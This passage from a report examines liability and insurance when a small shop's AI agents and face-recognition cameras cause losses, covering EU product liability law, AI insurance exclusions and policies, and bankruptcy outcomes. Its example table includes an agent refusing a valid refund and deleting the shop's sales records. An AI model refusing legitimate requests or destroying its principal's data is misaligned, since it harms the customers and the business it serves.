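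The directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

| What happens in the example shop | Would the directive help? |
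|---|---|
| The agent refuses a valid refund of €15 | No, the customer has only lost money |
| The cameras scan visitors unlawfully | No, a breach of privacy is not enough by itself |
| The system mistakes a customer for a thief | Only if she suffers medically recognised harm or another listed loss |
| A software fault closes the door on her hand | Yes |
| The agent says a cake contains no nuts, and she has an allergic reaction | Perhaps, though the supplier could argue that the fault lay in the shop's information, not the software |
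| The agent deletes the shop's sales records | No, only individuals can claim, and these are business data |

The manufacturer is liable first. If it is outside the EU, the claimant can turn to the importer or to the manufacturer's authorised representative. A shop that only uses a supplier's agent is normally not liable under the directive, but a shop that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer. An owner who asks a freelancer to build one could therefore be liable without fault for injuries it causes, and could also become a provider under the AI Act.

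In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which might have helped with some of the other losses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would have done little for a customer with a faulty charger, who has a contract claim and doesn't have to prove fault, but it might have done more for someone wrongly turned away at the door, who has no contract.

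### Insurers start to exclude AI

A small American shop often has a general liability policy, which covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury". The last typically includes defamation, wrongful detention and some invasions of privacy. A wrong refund or an overcharge is normally none of these, so the policy would not have covered much of what a customer-service agent gets wrong, even before insurers began to worry about AI.

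In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for all three types of injury, another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies on products and completed work. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses".

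If the example shop's agent writes a message calling an innocent customer a thief and a loudspeaker plays it, the exclusion would clearly apply. If the camera system only locks her in, it is less certain that the exclusion applies. The insurer could argue that a face match is a "response", and the shop could reply that comparing two faces does not create anything. American courts usually resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* also argues that broad wording does not necessarily settle whether a loss is covered.

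It was unclear in mid-2026 how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers might hesitate because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to a business that uses it everywhere. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, argued that without them insurers might "just walk away from the risk". A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover and so stands to gain from the exclusions, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

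The insurer Berkley has a much wider exclusion for some other types of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from professional mistakes. It excludes claims based on the use of AI "by any person or entity", so it might apply even if the AI belonged to the shop's supplier or a customer.

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that a firm can have several policies and a loss that none of them covers, because each insurer is narrowing its cover separately. Whether a policy applies usually depends on the legal claim rather than the technology. If the example shop's agent rejected a job applicant because of her race, she would probably bring an employment claim, which the shop's cyber policy would be unlikely to cover.

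Insurers have dealt with biometric claims for longer. After a customer sued the tanning salon Krishna Schaumburg Tan under BIPA, the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2021 that the salon's insurer had to defend the salon under its ordinary business policies. Insurers have since often added exclusions that name biometric data or BIPA. Jones Day (2026) says such claims may still fall under cyber, errors and omissions or general liability policies. An owner who installs face recognition needs to check all three types of policy and ideally get the insurer's answer in writing.

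### New policies for AI errors

Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI, including some of the losses that general policies exclude.

| Policy | What it covers | Published limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, through the Lloyd's market in London | Claims over errors by chatbots and agents, including legal costs | Up to $25 million per organisation; the system must have performed below initial expectations |
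| Testudo | Financial loss, defamation, injury and some data disclosures caused by AI output | Not available to developers and vendors that customise AI models |
| HSB, for small and medium-sized firms | Injury, property damage, and privacy and advertising claims | Partner insurers can approve limits up to $100,000 themselves |
| QBE | Fines under the EU AI Act | 2.5% of the policy's total limit |

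Armilla AI (2026) announced the $25 million limit in January. The condition matters more to a small shop than the limit does. The Stack gives the example of a chatbot whose error rate rises from 5% to 15%. If the example shop's agent overcharged on 1% of visits when the policy began and still does, the shop presumably couldn't claim for the 400 wrong charges a year. If the rate rose to 3%, it might be able to. Armilla said its policy would have covered a case like Air Canada's only if the chatbot had performed significantly worse than expected, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. An owner may buy the policy to cover a single bad answer, but one bad answer would not show that the chatbot had performed significantly worse than expected.

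HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched its policy for small firms in March 2026. One of HSB's examples is a cleaning robot that collides with a customer. In another, from its launch announcement, a shop employee uses a chatbot to write dishwasher installation instructions, and the customer's home floods. Neither source lists wrong refunds or overcharges among the covered losses. Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 in coverage without HSB, according to Jones in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, but the maximum payout may be higher.

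Some large policies provide very little cover for AI. According to The Stack, a $5 million errors and omissions policy might cover AI problems only up to $25,000. But QBE's 2.5% could be enough for a small shop. At that rate, a policy with a total limit of €720,000 would cover the €18,000 that the example shop could owe for breaching its duties as a deployer.

A supplier can also buy the insurance. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, has a policy that covers the actions of agents its customers deploy, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. Insurers offered it after the agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures under a testing standard called AIUC-1. A shop that uses the agents would still have to check whether it can claim on the policy or whether the policy protects only ElevenLabs.

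AIUC, the start-up behind the standard, argues that insurance creates "financial incentives to reduce the risk", as Fortune (2025) reports. This seems plausible for errors that an insurer can count. The incentive is weaker if customers don't notice the errors, because the insurer pays nothing for losses that nobody claims.

Insurance already pays for some AI losses. In a survey reported in the article *Gallagher Re*, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. The survey does not show how many of those clients were small shops.

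### A $2 million debt and $50,000 in the bank

Suppose the example shop is in Illinois and loses a class action over its door cameras. It owes each of its 2,000 visitors $1,000. It has $50,000 and a liability policy that excludes biometric claims, so the insurer pays neither the damages nor the shop's lawyers.

Divided equally, $50,000 would give each visitor $25, or 2.5 cents for every dollar the shop owes. The visitors would probably get less, because other people are usually entitled to payment before them:

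| | Amount | Left for the visitors |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's money | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| A bank loan secured on everything the shop owns | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| The cost of winding up the shop, and unpaid wages | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| The visitors' lawyers, if they take a third | $6,667 | $13,333 |
| Each visitor's share | | $6.67 |

The deductions are invented, but their order is typical of an American liquidation. A court could add the visitors' legal costs to the debt, but that doesn't help them when the shop has no money left.

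A customer the agent overcharged by $30 might be much better off if her bank reversed the payment before the shop went out of business, because the money would already have left the shop's account.

The visitors might recover more if the shop stayed open. American bankruptcy law has a simplified procedure that lets a small business keep trading and pay creditors from its spare income for three to five years. The owner would keep the business, though perhaps not the cameras. With $15,000 a year to spare, the shop could pay $75,000 over five years, or $37.50 per visitor before legal fees.

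### When the owner has to pay

If the shop is a company, its debts are normally not the owner's. A sole trader has no such protection and could lose personal savings or even a home. The owner of a company may also have to pay in several situations:

- The owner personally guaranteed a debt, as banks and landlords often require. The guarantee helps only the creditor who holds it, so the 2,000 visitors could not use it.
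- The owner took part in the wrongdoing. The FTC sued Air AI's three owners as well as their companies. BIPA also applies to individuals, so visitors might argue that an owner who installed and ran the cameras had collected their data personally.
- The owner ignored the separation between the business and private money, for instance by paying household bills from the shop's account. A court can then sometimes disregard the company, though American courts do this cautiously.
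- The owner took money out to keep it from creditors. If the owner transferred $200,000 to a relative after the lawsuit arrived, a court could order its return, which would add $100 per visitor before costs.

Even when owners are liable, they may be unable to pay. Air AI's owners told buyers that they had spent all their cash, used up their credit and given up their apartment.

Limited liability encourages people to start businesses, because a failed shop doesn't have to ruin them. A bank that lends to the shop can protect itself by charging more interest or asking for a guarantee. A visitor whose face the shop scanned had no chance to protect herself in these ways, so limited liability is harder to justify when it blocks her claim than when it blocks the bank's.

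### Compulsory insurance or supplier liability

A legislature could require shops that use face recognition to carry liability insurance, as most places require drivers to do. If the example shop had to carry $500,000 of cover with no biometric exclusion, its visitors could receive $250 each from the insurer, before legal fees. The insurer would also want to see how the shop obtained consent and might refuse to cover cameras at an open door, so the requirement might do more good by preventing scans than by compensating people for them.

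The cost is hard to estimate because nobody has published a reliable rate of claims for shops like this one. If one such shop in a hundred lost a claim for the full $500,000 each year, insurers would have to charge each shop at least $5,000 a year, or 0.8% of the example shop's turnover, plus their own expenses. Insurers dislike pricing a risk they can't estimate, and if they refused to sell the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. Blycha and colleagues make a related objection to strict liability, which they say will discourage firms from using agents at all if the firms have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

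Insurance could also make owners less careful, although a large excess (the part of each loss that the owner pays) would reduce that problem. Officials would have to check that small shops had bought the policy, and few authorities have the staff to do so.

If the supplier were liable to the shops' customers, no one would have to check every shop. The supplier earns money from all the shops and can correct a fault in its software for all of them at once. Under BIPA, a camera supplier that controls the data may already be liable alongside the shop. But if 500 shops each owed $2 million because of the same defective consent screen, the supplier would face claims of $1 billion and would probably go bankrupt too.

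Suppliers also object that they can't control what each shop does. A camera company can't make an owner ask visitors to sign, and an agent's supplier doesn't write the shop's returns policy. If suppliers had to pay for those mistakes, they would raise prices or stop selling to small shops. This is a good argument against making suppliers liable for everything, but it doesn't apply to a faulty update or an unsafe default setting, which a shop can't detect or correct.

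A supplier may be as unable to pay as the shop that relies on it. Air AI lacked the money to compensate its customers, just as the example shop lacks the money to compensate its visitors. A legislature could therefore require suppliers to insure against the faults they control, and let shops and their customers claim on that insurance. Subscription prices would rise to cover the premiums, and a start-up that couldn't get insurance would be unable to sell its agent. Some useful products would never reach small shops, but an owner would also be less likely to pay $30,000 for a guarantee that the supplier could not honour.
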